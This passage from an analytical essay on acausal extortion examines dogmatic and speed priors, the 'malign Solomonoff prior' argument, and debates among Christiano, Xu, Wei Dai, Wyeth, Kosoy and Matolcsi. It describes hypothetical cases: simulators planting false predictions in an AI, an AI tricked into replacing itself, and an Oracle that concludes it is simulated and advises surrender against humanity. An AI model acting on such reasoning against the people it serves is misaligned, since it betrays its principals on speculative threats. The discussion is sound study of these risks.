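2. Choose any universal prior, meaning one that gives every environment in the class a weight above zero. The average of all the environments under these weights is the ordinary mixture.
3. Define a punishing environment. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the reward is 0 for ever, which is the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
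4. Choose a small number ε. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps a share of its old weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The theorem is that the policy's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed the policy so far and expects more than ε from continuing.

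To see why, let ε be 0.01. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.99 for the punishing environment and 0.01 for the ordinary mixture. Suppose the policy earns only 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the best possible future.

| | Follow the policy | Leave the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in the punishing environment (weight 0.99) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reward in the ordinary mixture (weight 0.01) | 0.02 | At most 1 |
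| Expected reward | 0.02 | At most 0.0099 |

Even if leaving would earn the best possible future in the ordinary mixture, the agent stays and puts up with a fiftieth of it.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the agent discounts the future enough for its total reward to be finite. An agent leaves the policy only when it expects so little reward from it that hell would be hardly any worse. If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, a suitable prior can hold it to any policy for its whole life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own weighted average by giving each environment a punishing twin with a much higher weight.

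The theorem shows that an agent open to every computable possibility, and willing to learn, can still be vulnerable to imagined threats. None of this is evidence that threateners are likely, because the punishing environment is a rule with no goals, and Leike and Hutter choose a different prior to suit each policy.

The result also comes from the threat's weight rather than the size of the penalty, since no agent here can lose more than 1. If the punishing environment had a relative weight of 2<sup>-100</sup>, the agent would abandon the policy for any improvement larger than about 10<sup>-30</sup>. So when rewards are bounded, a threatener with a low weight has almost no power. The alien in another branch needs an unbounded penalty to make up for its low weight.

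Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the machine behind the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but it is difficult to find a rule that excludes it. Requiring that an acceptable machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short translator would not exclude a dogmatic machine that makes a simple demand. The dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with a translator of only 7 bits if ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the translator's length depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the standard machine, the policy and ε, so a simple demand such as "do nothing" adds few bits. The requirement also leaves open which machine is the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one by ranking universal machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but found that no stable ranking exists.

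### A threat that is always obeyed is never tested

Experience does not correct a dogmatic prior while the agent obeys. Evidence changes the relative weights of two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what happened, and the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture differ only in what follows disobedience. In the example, the punishing environment starts with a weight of 0.99 and has exactly the same weight after a million steps of obedience.

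Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of actions it takes, but not, in general, the rewards of actions it never takes. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but its dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy of getting only every third bit right. It averages 1/3 per bit forever, while random guessing would average 1/2.

A single act of disobedience would show whether the punishing environment is real, because any reward above 0 would refute it completely. The agent never disobeys, since it is 99% sure that it would lose all future reward. Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate drive to explore, as in an agent called BayesExp, but concede that such an agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Few people would want to test a threat of torture by disobeying it.

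They also identify two cases in which the dogmatic prior fails. An agent that cares only about its next reward can succeed at predicting sequences, because threats about the distant future don't deter it. And if the prior covers only environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was, which excludes a permanent hell, a sufficiently far-sighted agent eventually does as well as possible.

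Experience rules out more punishing environments for people than for AIXI, which never tests the punisher in the theorem. Any adult has already broken nearly every policy one could name and has not gone to hell, so experience has refuted the environments that punish the first departure at once. The remaining environments punish an act the person has yet to commit, or they punish later. Roko's AI would punish later, because it does not exist yet. So would an alien that lets its copies live normally for years before it tortures them. Refusing such a threatener and coming to no harm for a month is weak evidence against it, since it would have left the victim alone for that month anyway.

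### Penalising long computations

The Solomonoff prior gives two programs of equal length the same weight even if one takes a second to run and the other takes a billion years, whereas Schmidhuber's speed prior gives the slower one less weight. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the speed prior by imagining a monkey that types programs at random but has to type a time limit first. If the program has not finished within that limit, its output is blank.

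Filan and colleagues study a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = sum over programs p that print x of 2<sup>-length(p)</sup> / (number of steps p takes)

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Filan and colleagues prove that the outputs no program can produce within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. If every program that produces a threatener's world takes more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps, that world and all other outputs that take that long have a combined weight of at most 10<sup>-60</sup>, however short their programs are.

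This greatly reduces the weight of threateners in large worlds. A program that reached Tegmark's nearest exact copy of you by computing all the space in between, even at one step per metre, would have a weight below 1 in 10<sup>10<sup>29</sup></sup>. Distance in time has a similar effect. Schmidhuber estimates that the probability that our universe will last 2<sup>n</sup> times as long as it has so far is at most 2<sup>-n</sup>, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. A threatener that can arise only when the universe is 1,024 times its present age would have at most 1 chance in 1,024 of ever existing.

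The speed prior takes much less weight from threateners near us. An AI built on Earth within a century would add almost nothing to the time it takes to compute a universe that is already billions of years old. The speed prior also doesn't rule out a bare punishing rule, since a reward of 0 for ever is about the quickest thing a program can print. Leike and Hutter say that any Bayesian agent whose environments respond to its actions can have a dogmatic prior if someone can adjust the prior's weights freely.

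Anyone who adopts the speed prior to discount a remote alien's threats also commits to an unusual prediction about physics. Truly random events would take endless computation, so Schmidhuber predicts that a short and fast program determines when each neutron decays, and that physicists could in principle discover it. Most physicists believe that the timing is random, but Schmidhuber says that nobody has looked systematically for a pattern.

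The table below applies each prior to one threatener, whose program is 100 bits longer than the ordinary world's and takes 10<sup>30</sup> times as many steps. It assumes that doing X takes a day and is certain to prevent the penalty. Every row except the first, which uses the LessWrong commenter's figures, also assumes that the ordinary world is the only alternative.

| Prior | Probability that refusal brings the penalty | Penalty at which doing X breaks even |
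| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 10<sup>-200</sup> | 10<sup>200</sup> days |
| Speed prior | 8 × 10<sup>-61</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>60</sup> days |
| Solomonoff prior, first machine | 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> days |
| Solomonoff prior, second machine | Almost 1 | Just over 1 day |
| Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 days |

Every prior in the table except the equal weights is based on an established method of prediction. Under the priors in the last two rows, a sensible person would do X.

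### How good Solomonoff's claim is

The disagreement would matter less if one of these priors were better justified than the rest. Solomonoff's prior has the most ambitious defenders, some of whom think it may solve the problem of induction. Researchers have also recently become interested in it again as a way to understand why deep learning works. Sterkenburg doubts that it can do either.

The main result in favour of the Solomonoff prior is that its predictions almost certainly converge on the true probabilities if a computable process generates the observations. Sterkenburg attributes this to the prior giving every such process a weight above zero. The proof does not use the preference for short programs, and he doubts that the preference adds anything. But the figure of 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup> for the threatener came entirely from that preference, which halves the weight for each extra bit.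 So a prior that gave the threatener a thousand times as much weight, or a thousandth as much, could have the same guarantee.

The prior is also impossible to compute, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam found an argument in 1963 that this sort of trouble is unavoidable. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence of bits that the method never learns to predict. Each bit in the sequence is the one the method gives a lower probability, based on the bits so far (if the probabilities are equal, either bit will do). So no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

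Solomonoff's defenders reply that it doesn't matter that his prior is uncomputable, because we can at least approximate it. Sterkenburg answers that this advice gives almost no guidance, since any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of machine and of limits on computation. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that defenders cannot combine this reply with their claim that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run. That claim relies on the different versions of the prior converging, and two approximations may never converge.

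Sterkenburg concludes that every usable method of learning makes restrictive assumptions, and that we should ask which assumptions suit the situation. Someone who gives an imagined threatener a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> should therefore justify their choice of the machine on which they counted the bits. Most people would call a machine absurd if it had a built-in command for punishing the disobedient, and they are probably right. But they are relying on their own judgement about what is plausible, which the invariance theorem does not support.

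### Weights of exactly zero

If some judgement is unavoidable, a victim might prefer to give all such threateners a weight of exactly zero. Zero times any finite penalty is zero, so the victim could stop calculating. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent's prior must be regular, meaning that it gives every possibility a weight above zero. According to Sterkenburg, the established view among Bayesians is that rationality requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent and to change with the evidence in the right way, but does not determine their starting values. That view permits a weight of zero for threateners, but unfortunately it also permits the dogmatic prior.

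Evidence can never raise a weight of zero, because updating multiplies a hypothesis's weight by some number. If a threatener appeared in the sky and proved its powers, an agent that had given it zero weight would have to prefer any other explanation that fitted, however far-fetched. If none of the agent's hypotheses allowed for what it saw, updating would require dividing by zero, and the agent could make no further predictions.

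Giving threateners a very small weight avoids this and loses little accuracy. Suppose a predictor's loss on each prediction is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to what then happened, so that a correct guess at even odds loses one bit. Sterkenburg gives a proof that a predictor which averages over many hypotheses never loses more than −log<sub>2</sub>(w) bits in total compared with any one of them, where w is that hypothesis's initial weight. A weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> on a threatener therefore limits the extra loss to 100 bits over any length of time, while a weight of zero leaves it unlimited.

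This is a good argument for regularity in science, but it doesn't cover every kind of threatener. The punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent obeys, so an obedient agent that dropped it from its prior would predict just as well. The same is true of an alien that will only hurt people in its own branch, since nothing it does will ever show up in the victim's observations. But dropping the alien could worsen the predictions of a victim who might be one of its copies, because a copy would eventually notice the torture.

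The Solomonoff prior is also a precedent for excluding some worlds entirely. It gives no weight to a world whose laws no computer could carry out, although nobody has shown that a computer could carry out the laws of ours. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

Deciding what to exclude is harder. An agent that gave zero weight to every environment in which one wrong act ends all future reward would be immune to the dogmatic prior, but it would also see no danger in walking off a cliff. If it excluded only penalties that other agents impose, it would avoid cliffs but ignore kidnappers. The narrowest option is to exclude only threateners that could never leave any trace in the victim's experience. This would not make the agent's predictions worse, but it would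 not protect against the case that worries people most, in which the victim is a copy and would feel the penalty.

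## How simulations could raise a threatener's weight

The threatener's weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> under the Solomonoff prior depends on its program being 100 bits longer than the ordinary world's. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to doubt that the program has to be longer. Agents in another, very simple universe might simulate people like the victim. A program that produces the victim's experiences by running that universe could then be as short as one that runs ours, or shorter. The victim would have to take seriously that they might be living in a simulation whose owners could punish them. People call this the malign prior argument because, if it works, the prior gives hostile agents influence over anyone who uses it.

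### From a simple universe to a false prediction

Mark Xu set out the argument at greater length in 2020. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A short program can run a whole universe, since the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours.
2. Some of these universes produce agents with goals, who spread until they control much of their surroundings.
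3. The agents discover that their universe follows a short program. They realise that anyone elsewhere who predicts with the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to that program, and so to whatever it prints.
4. The program also has to specify which part of the universe to print. The agents guess which places are simplest to specify, such as cells near the starting pattern, and take control of them.
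5. They look for people in other universes who are about to use the prior for an important decision. In the places they control, they write out the same observations that those people have made, so their program predicts as well as the true one.
6. When the decision comes, they write something false, for instance that disaster will follow unless the person does X.

According to Xu, a program that is right for a million bits and then wrong need not be longer than one that is always right, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The program describes only a simple universe and a place to read from, and the agents who evolve there decide when to lie.

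Xu uses an awkward programming language to illustrate how the shortest route to our observations could pass through another universe. Programmers in this language must type every letter of a command ten times, but can type text inside quotation marks as usual. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Printing it through the command exec, which runs quoted text as an ordinary program, takes 66. The saving grows with the length of the program, so nearly every program worth writing in this language would use exec. A simple universe full of agents might offer a similar shortcut.

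A program that predicts an agent's observations through a simulation could be shorter than one that predicts them directly, because the direct program needs a long final step. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, explains this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The laws of physics may be short, but they describe things like particles and fields. To predict what an agent will see, a program also needs extremely complicated "bridge rules" that translate these into, say, the pixels of one particular camera. Simulators can copy the camera's output into something much easier to describe, such as their own universe's version of an electron's spin. If this saves 100 bits overall, the simulation becomes 2<sup>100</sup> times as likely as the ordinary world.

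### How long the simulators' program might be

Xu tried to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with agents in it. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 block of cells, which takes 8 bytes, and allows 2 more for choosing which cell to read and how often. With the 6-byte program, that makes 16 bytes, and Xu suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By contrast, he thinks that someone making an important decision with the prior would have at least a million bytes of data to feed into it first.

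The simulators also gain by choosing their targets. Since the prior depends on the choice of machine, only some versions of it favour the simulators' universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version. By ignoring the rest, the simulators can put a million to a billion times as much weight on the predictions they care about. If they care about only one decision in a thousand, they gain another factor of 1,000.

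Xu admits that all these figures are guesses, and they don't show that the simulators win. By choosing their targets, the simulators gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits, but even the shortest description of a universe in Xu's range takes 80. A commenter objected that the megabyte is irrelevant, because the simulators' program should be compared with the true explanation of the data, which is much shorter than the data written out in full. Xu replied that he meant a megabyte after the best possible compression. But then the shortest program for the data is a megabyte long, and we still don't know whether it is the simulators' program or the ordinary one.

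Another critic, in a long exchange with Christiano, tried to estimate the difference directly. The critic's best guesses for the simulators' route came to 96 bits:

| What the program has to secure | Best guess in bits | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program prints nothing before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly what it will print | 40 | 18–150 |
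| They decide to copy other people's observations | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie | 5 | 1–12 |

The critic estimates that a program that went straight to the observations of important decision makers, without any agents, would need about 30 bits, giving it nearly 10<sup>20</sup> times the weight of the simulators' program. Christiano thought the simulators' program would have overwhelmingly more weight, because a civilisation can build a signal that is easier to describe than "an important decision". Since two people who have studied the question closely disagree about which program is shorter, 2<sup>-100</sup> could be far too low a weight for a threatener, but there is no agreed figure to replace it.

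### Wei Dai's comparison of two planets

Wei Dai tried to avoid most of this guesswork by comparing two programs that have much in common. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes the comparison in full. Predictoria is a planet whose inhabitants use the Solomonoff prior. Adversaria is a civilisation that has colonised its universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. The two universes have the same laws of physics but may have started differently. Wei Dai imagines each simulation as a physical replica of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

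Let K stand for the length of the shortest description of something, given whatever comes before it in the sum. Then the shortest programs have these lengths:

Real Predictoria = K(laws) + K(its universe's starting conditions) + K(where the planet is)

Simulated Predictoria = K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(where the simulation is)

The first terms are identical. Wei Dai expects the totals to be close, because the second program doesn't have to describe Adversaria's computers or its plans. Both arise as the program runs the laws forward from the starting conditions.

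Wyeth adds a reason why the last term might favour the simulation. Under the Solomonoff prior, observations could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, so the program for the real planet needs bits to specify a thinking being. Adversaria simulates only decision makers, so a program that starts from Adversaria can omit most of those bits.

To see how much the difference in length matters, suppose the simulators punish everyone who refuses to do X, X takes a day, and doing X is certain to prevent the penalty.

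| Simulators' program, compared with the real world's | Probability that the victim is simulated | Penalty at which doing X breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bits longer | 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> days |
| 10 bits longer | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 days |
| The same length | 1/2 | 2 days |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.999 | Just over 1 day |

The table includes only one simulation. Wei Dai gives each of the trillion simulations about the same weight as the real planet, so together they far outweigh it. He admits that this requires a fair share of advanced civilisations to become simulators, but thinks the number of simulations would make up for those that don't.

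Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Whether this is right depends on how a program locates a simulation. If it has to give raw coordinates, each simulation takes about the same number of bits to locate, and their weights add up. If it can describe the group as "the simulations run by Adversaria" and pick one by number, the number takes about 40 bits. Each simulation then has about a trillionth of the weight a single one would have, so the total hardly changes.

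### Whether simulators could find their targets

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the simulators can't simulate anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior, because no computer can calculate it and the simulators live inside a computer program. They could look for people who use a computable substitute, but a practical one would have to favour programs that finish quickly, as the speed prior does. It would give almost no weight to a program that runs a universe for billions of years before it prints anything, so the simulators would have little influence on the priors that people use.

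The simulators would also end up simulating themselves. Their target considers many programs, including the simulators' own universe, which contains a simulation of the target, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the simulators reached the prediction they wanted to change, the moment for changing it would already have passed.

Defenders reply that the simulators can reason about their targets without simulating them exactly. One commenter imagined ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess what makes the government trust one adviser over another, and exploit it, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, some chess programs play well even though they assume moves far ahead will be random. But nostalgebraist answered that in a system that refers to itself, a small error at each layer can change the overall behaviour completely.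 Nobody in the discussion had a formal model to settle the disagreement.

I would expect the objection to do more damage to precise manipulation than to crude threats.

To plant one false sentence in a stranger's predictions, a threatener must know in detail how the stranger makes them. It needs to know much less to make it generally known that it punishes the disobedient. Human victims reason loosely about what the Solomonoff prior might contain rather than calculating with it, so a rough argument that simulators are common could be enough to frighten them.

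### What the accuracy guarantees rule out

Some critics argue that simulators cannot matter for long, because a predictor can lose only a limited number of bits in total and each successful lie uses up some of them. Under the Solomonoff prior, the limit is the length of the true program. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long, and each lie makes the predictor give a probability of only 1 in 1,024 to what then happens. The predictor loses 10 bits on each lie, so the simulators can tell at most 100 lies.

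A hundred lies may be enough, since simulators could, as Christiano replies, save them for decisions where the user gets no feedback or gets it too late to recover. In Kosoy's example, simulators predict something wonderful if an AI replaces itself with a different AI and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and when the prediction fails, it is no longer there to learn from it. A commenter on Wyeth's post thought the limit did nothing to prevent such well-timed lies, and talked of paying $400 for a convincing explanation of why it would.

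The limit also applies only if the world is computable and doesn't react to the predictor. It protects less against threats than against promises, because a broken promise exposes the simulators, but they may never have to carry out a threat if the victim obeys.

Wei Dai thinks simulators could even stop the evidence from reducing their weight. Once a simulation has served its purpose, they can shut it down and start a new one from the real planet's latest history, in which nobody has interfered. However long Predictoria goes without an intervention, just as many simulations would still match everything its inhabitants have seen.

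Wyeth answers that a full description of such a simulation must also specify when the intervention comes, and that few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 2<sup>20</sup> moments, or about a million, can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. That is at most about one in a million moments if the history contains a trillion. As easily described moments become rarer, Predictoria should learn that it is not in a simulation that somebody interrupts. It would learn this very slowly, though, and Wyeth concedes that fear of Adversaria might influence the planet for many years, especially around important decisions.

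### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument. If good reasoning says that we may be in a simulation, he thought, we should take that seriously, and nobody has attacked us. He now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but his post lists a good deal that Adversaria would need:

- Its universe must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to find the decision maker on the real Predictoria, and would not need Adversaria.
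- Life probably has to evolve fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have a lot of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are attempting the same thing.

Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

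Defenders have answers to several of these points. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, and the program for the real world also has to specify when to start reading. The simulators could even produce an unusual signal to mark the place, which would let them prepare for as long as they liked. They don't have to care very much, either. Christiano points out that a civilisation with only a 1% chance of making the attempt would lose just 7 bits. On coordination, Xu thinks that simulators with opposed aims could share their influence instead of cancelling one another out.

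If a universe had an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting each of the six conditions, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of meeting them all, which would lower the simulators' weight by about 20 bits. If the two programs were otherwise equally long, the penalty at which a day's work breaks even would rise from two days to about a million days. If shorter bridge rules gave the simulators a 100-bit advantage, losing 20 bits would make almost no difference.

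Even if Adversaria met every condition, Wyeth doesn't think it would start with much more weight than the alternatives, and he expects it to lose weight over time. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

### Hypotheses that start from the observer

Wyeth changed his mind partly because the Solomonoff prior doesn't take for granted that its user is part of the universe. He compares the malign prior argument to a bad argument for God: you could so easily have been a rock that a thinking creator must have wanted you to exist, so you should find out what He wants. This would persuade only someone who had seriously expected to be a rock. The Solomonoff prior puts its user in much the same position, because it assigns a low probability to the user running inside a robot.

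Kosoy traces the problem to hypotheses that describe the world from the agent's own point of view. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But for an agent whose hypotheses are about its own pixels, "all black" is a very short description, so adding this condition makes the hypothesis only a few bits longer.

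Simulators benefit from the same fault. On the ordinary hypothesis, nothing explains why the AI is this agent and not a clump of dust in outer space, so the program has to specify that it is. If simulators copied this agent because it makes important decisions, their interest explains why it sees what it sees.

The explanation works only for some observers. Kosoy contrasts a godlike being, whom wizards summon to save their world, with a milkmaid who lives there. The being can explain its extraordinary position by supposing that simulators wanted to influence it, but they would have little reason to target a milkmaid. Most people who worry about acausal extortion are closer to the milkmaid's position, so the argument gives a threatener much less weight from their point of view, even if it works for a powerful AI.

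Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the universe from outside. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where that code is running in the universe a hypothesis describes, and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. Hypotheses no longer need bridge rules, so simulators can't gain by offering simpler ones. Kosoy conjectures that agents of this kind who share a universe would reach the same beliefs, including about whether they are in a simulation, but she has not proved it.

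Kosoy claims only that this takes away the simulators' astronomical advantage, not that it removes them from the prior. Christiano doubts that it goes far enough. A cautious AI might act only when all its serious hypotheses agree. But if it ignores any hypothesis with less than a billionth of the total weight, the true hypothesis counts only if it is within 30 bits of the simulators'.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, mentions a more direct solution, an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses. Designing one would draw on what Kosoy calls metacosmology, a field that doesn't exist yet. It would study which simple laws produce intelligent life, what such life tends to want, and what resources it has. She warns that an atheist prior might be very difficult to build, and that knowledge of metacosmology could itself be dangerous unless people first committed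 to refusing blackmail.

An atheist prior would also make the agent ignore good evidence, as any weight of zero would. Kosoy gives an example in which physicists find that a constant of nature has exactly the value that simulators would prefer, and they have no other explanation for it.

### Simulations without the Solomonoff prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on program lengths. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people ask the Oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight or if they give in. Humanity would almost certainly win a war, so the obvious answer is that the president will be happier if they fight.

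The Oracle, however, reasons that a short simulation of itself answering this question would take little computation. Some civilisation might run millions of simulated Oracles for every real one in its position, to influence the real ones. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the aliens' values are more common among possible civilisations than humanity's, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show it a contented president if it advised surrender and a disappointed one if it advised war, so it advises surrender.

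These simulators can live in a universe like ours if they have enough computers. Matolcsi therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether very simple universes produce civilisations, or whether anyone can compute the Solomonoff prior. His simulators gain weight by running many simulations, while Xu's may need only one, in a place that is easy to describe.

In an infinite universe, counting simulations makes no sense without a measure. The Solomonoff prior provides one, but Matolcsi finds it strange that this measure gives more weight to moments that are easier to describe. A friend who accepts this view told him that humanity greatly benefited our souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because experiences near such a landmark are easier to pick out.

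### Weighing each case by what is at stake

Matolcsi doesn't dispute the Oracle's odds, but he thinks people went wrong by asking for a probability when they cared about expected value. The decision determines who controls a large region of space if it is made in the real universe, but it affects only the small world the simulators chose to run if it is made in a simulation that takes little compute.

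Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one. Giving in means losing the equivalent of 10<sup>12</sup> lives in the real case, and refusing means losing 1,000 lives in each simulation. Refusing therefore loses 10<sup>9</sup> lives in total, a thousandth of what giving in loses. People should refuse, even though the odds are a million to one that they are simulated.

Matolcsi believes that when he writes about simulations, he is probably in a small one that will end when he finishes, possibly with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because money would be worthless if his world were about to end, while in the real world it could help protect humanity's future. He therefore acts almost as if he were not simulated, and advises readers against changing their lives because of the argument.

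This works well for decisions about who will control the future, but less well against a threatener who can choose the penalty. In the example, giving in becomes the better choice once the penalty for refusing exceeds a million lives per simulation. Matolcsi acknowledges that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators might reward people in their own universe. He answers that real decisions in such a huge universe would matter even more. That may be true of decisions about territory, but it doesn't follow when a threatener asks only for a day's work. The real stakes are then a single day, unless the victim would have used it for something as important as preventing human extinction.

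### An agent that cares only about its own fate

Weighing by importance doesn't help a purely selfish agent. The real universe may contain far more than the simulation, but the agent doesn't care about the rest of it, and a given amount of pain is equally bad for the agent in either place. Suppose there are a million threatened copies for every original, and the penalty for refusing is as bad as losing ten days. Refusing costs the agent almost ten days on average, while doing X costs one. If the penalty were as bad as losing 20,000 days, the agent would have reason to comply as soon as its chance of being a threatened copy exceeded 1 in 20,000. (This takes the copies as given, although simulators who expected a refusal might not run them.)

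Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish agents. He suspects that caring about "this me" and not about the other copies is incoherent. He does find a different version of selfishness coherent, in which an agent cares about others according to how similar they are to itself, and so would care about its copies.

That version doesn't escape the threat either. Suppose the agent cares equally about the original and its million copies, and they all decide alike. They lose 1,000,001 days in total by doing X and ten million by refusing, so the agent still does X. Matolcsi's best guess is that a selfish person should help humanity keep control of the future, secure a share of its wealth, and perhaps spend some of that on happy simulations of their earlier self. This could reverse the result if doing X would ruin the plan. For example, an agent should refuse if doing X would stop it from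 giving its copies a billion happy days. But it should still comply if X is a harmless day's work that leaves the plan intact.

A selfish agent needs to know how likely it is to be a threatened copy. Matolcsi puts his own odds of being in a small simulation below 50% when he is enjoying himself on a beach and above 50% when he is thinking about simulations, because he expects simulators to be especially curious about people who do that. For the same reason, they would be interested in someone worrying about the alien in another branch. But Matolcsi is guessing about simulators who want to learn how young civilisations think, and such simulators have no obvious reason to punish anyone.

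## What the threatener must know and stand to gain

Unlike a simulator that is only curious, a threatener must work out which of its victims would comply, decide that the threat is worth making, and carry it out against those who refuse. This takes knowledge and resources, so the probability of punishment depends partly on whether the threatener would gain enough to justify the effort.

### Agents in separate rooms

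Armstrong takes seriously trade between agents that can't be sure the others exist, though he rejects deals with agents that don't exist. In his model there are N rooms, and the agent in room i exists with probability p<sub>i</sub>. Each agent acts only in its own room and tries to maximise its own utility, though it may sacrifice some to help agents elsewhere. The agents never meet, may not know how many rooms there are, and can only guess at one another's values.

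A threatener in another room can punish only what is in its own room, such as copies of the victim, who might be one of them. It can't watch the victim, so it must predict whether the victim obeys. Anything it gains will be in the victim's room, which it will never see.

Armstrong uses the model to ask how doubt about the other agent's existence affects trade. Suppose two agents can each raise the other's utility, but giving gets harder: after giving x, an agent pays x per unit to give slightly more. If both certainly exist, each gives 1 unit at a total cost of 1/2, receives 1 unit, and so gains 1/2. Now suppose each thinks the other exists only with probability q. Each stops giving when the cost per unit reaches q, so it gives q at a cost of q<sup>2</sup>/2. With probability q, it has a partner who gives it q in return. Therefore

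expected gain = q × q − q<sup>2</sup>/2 = q<sup>2</sup>/2

If q is 1/10, the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain under certainty. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to be there and also gives less if it is. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) also has several toy examples in which the gains from trade shrink as an agent's belief in its partner falls.

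Threats involve the same two doubts. The threatener gains less on average if the victim may not exist, and the victim is less likely to obey if the threatener may not exist. If each thinks the other has a 1 in 10 chance of existing, and the victim's willingness to obey drops in proportion, the threatener's expected gain is a hundredth of what it would be if each were sure the other existed.

A threatener can compensate for the victim's doubt by threatening a larger penalty. The victim multiplies the probability by the penalty, so a penalty ten times as large makes up for a probability ten times as small. A trader who raised an offer in the same way would have to hand over ten times as much, while a larger penalty takes more of the threatener's resources only if the threatener has to inflict it. The threatener can't offset its own doubt this way, because no penalty makes the victim more likely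 to exist.

### Victims a distant threatener cannot single out

Armstrong points out that agents in other rooms know nothing about you in particular. They have at most a statistical picture of how the universe began and how often life evolves, perhaps with some simulations to add detail. An unusual agent can't inform them that it exists, so it gains little from acausal trade and is under little pressure to take part.

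In his example, many humans share the same values, and one of them becomes dictator. By coincidence, the dictator's way of making decisions is unconnected with everyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so the dictator can stop honouring acausal trades without changing how those agents treat humanity. The other humans can't plan to exploit this loophole, because a planned appointment would no longer be so unlikely.

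The same ignorance protects an unusual victim. A commenter under *Is acausal extortion possible?* said a threatener would have to look for a victim who had imagined the threatener in enough detail to know its values and had also worked out how the threat against the copies is supposed to work.

Another commenter argued that an alien could never learn about a person in a different quantum branch. The alien would have to decode interference between the branches, which fades exponentially, and decoding it would take more computing power than physics allows. The asker's alien tries to avoid this problem by simulating the other branches. But a simulation only shows the alien a person who might exist. To know whether a threat is worthwhile, the alien also needs to know how much of the multiverse contains such people.

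An AI built on Earth would have an easier task, since it could draw on records of the people it wanted to punish. Even so, estimates of how much a person's actions change their chance of being resurrected and tortured differ enormously. In the LessWrong thread where a commenter proposed equal weights, another commenter offered no calculation but guessed about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100, since enough of the person's brain state would have to survive, among other things. The person who started the thread, who also offered no calculation, put it above 1 in 1,000, arguing that a copy needn't be exact as long as it can't tell that it is a copy.

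### When a threat is worth making

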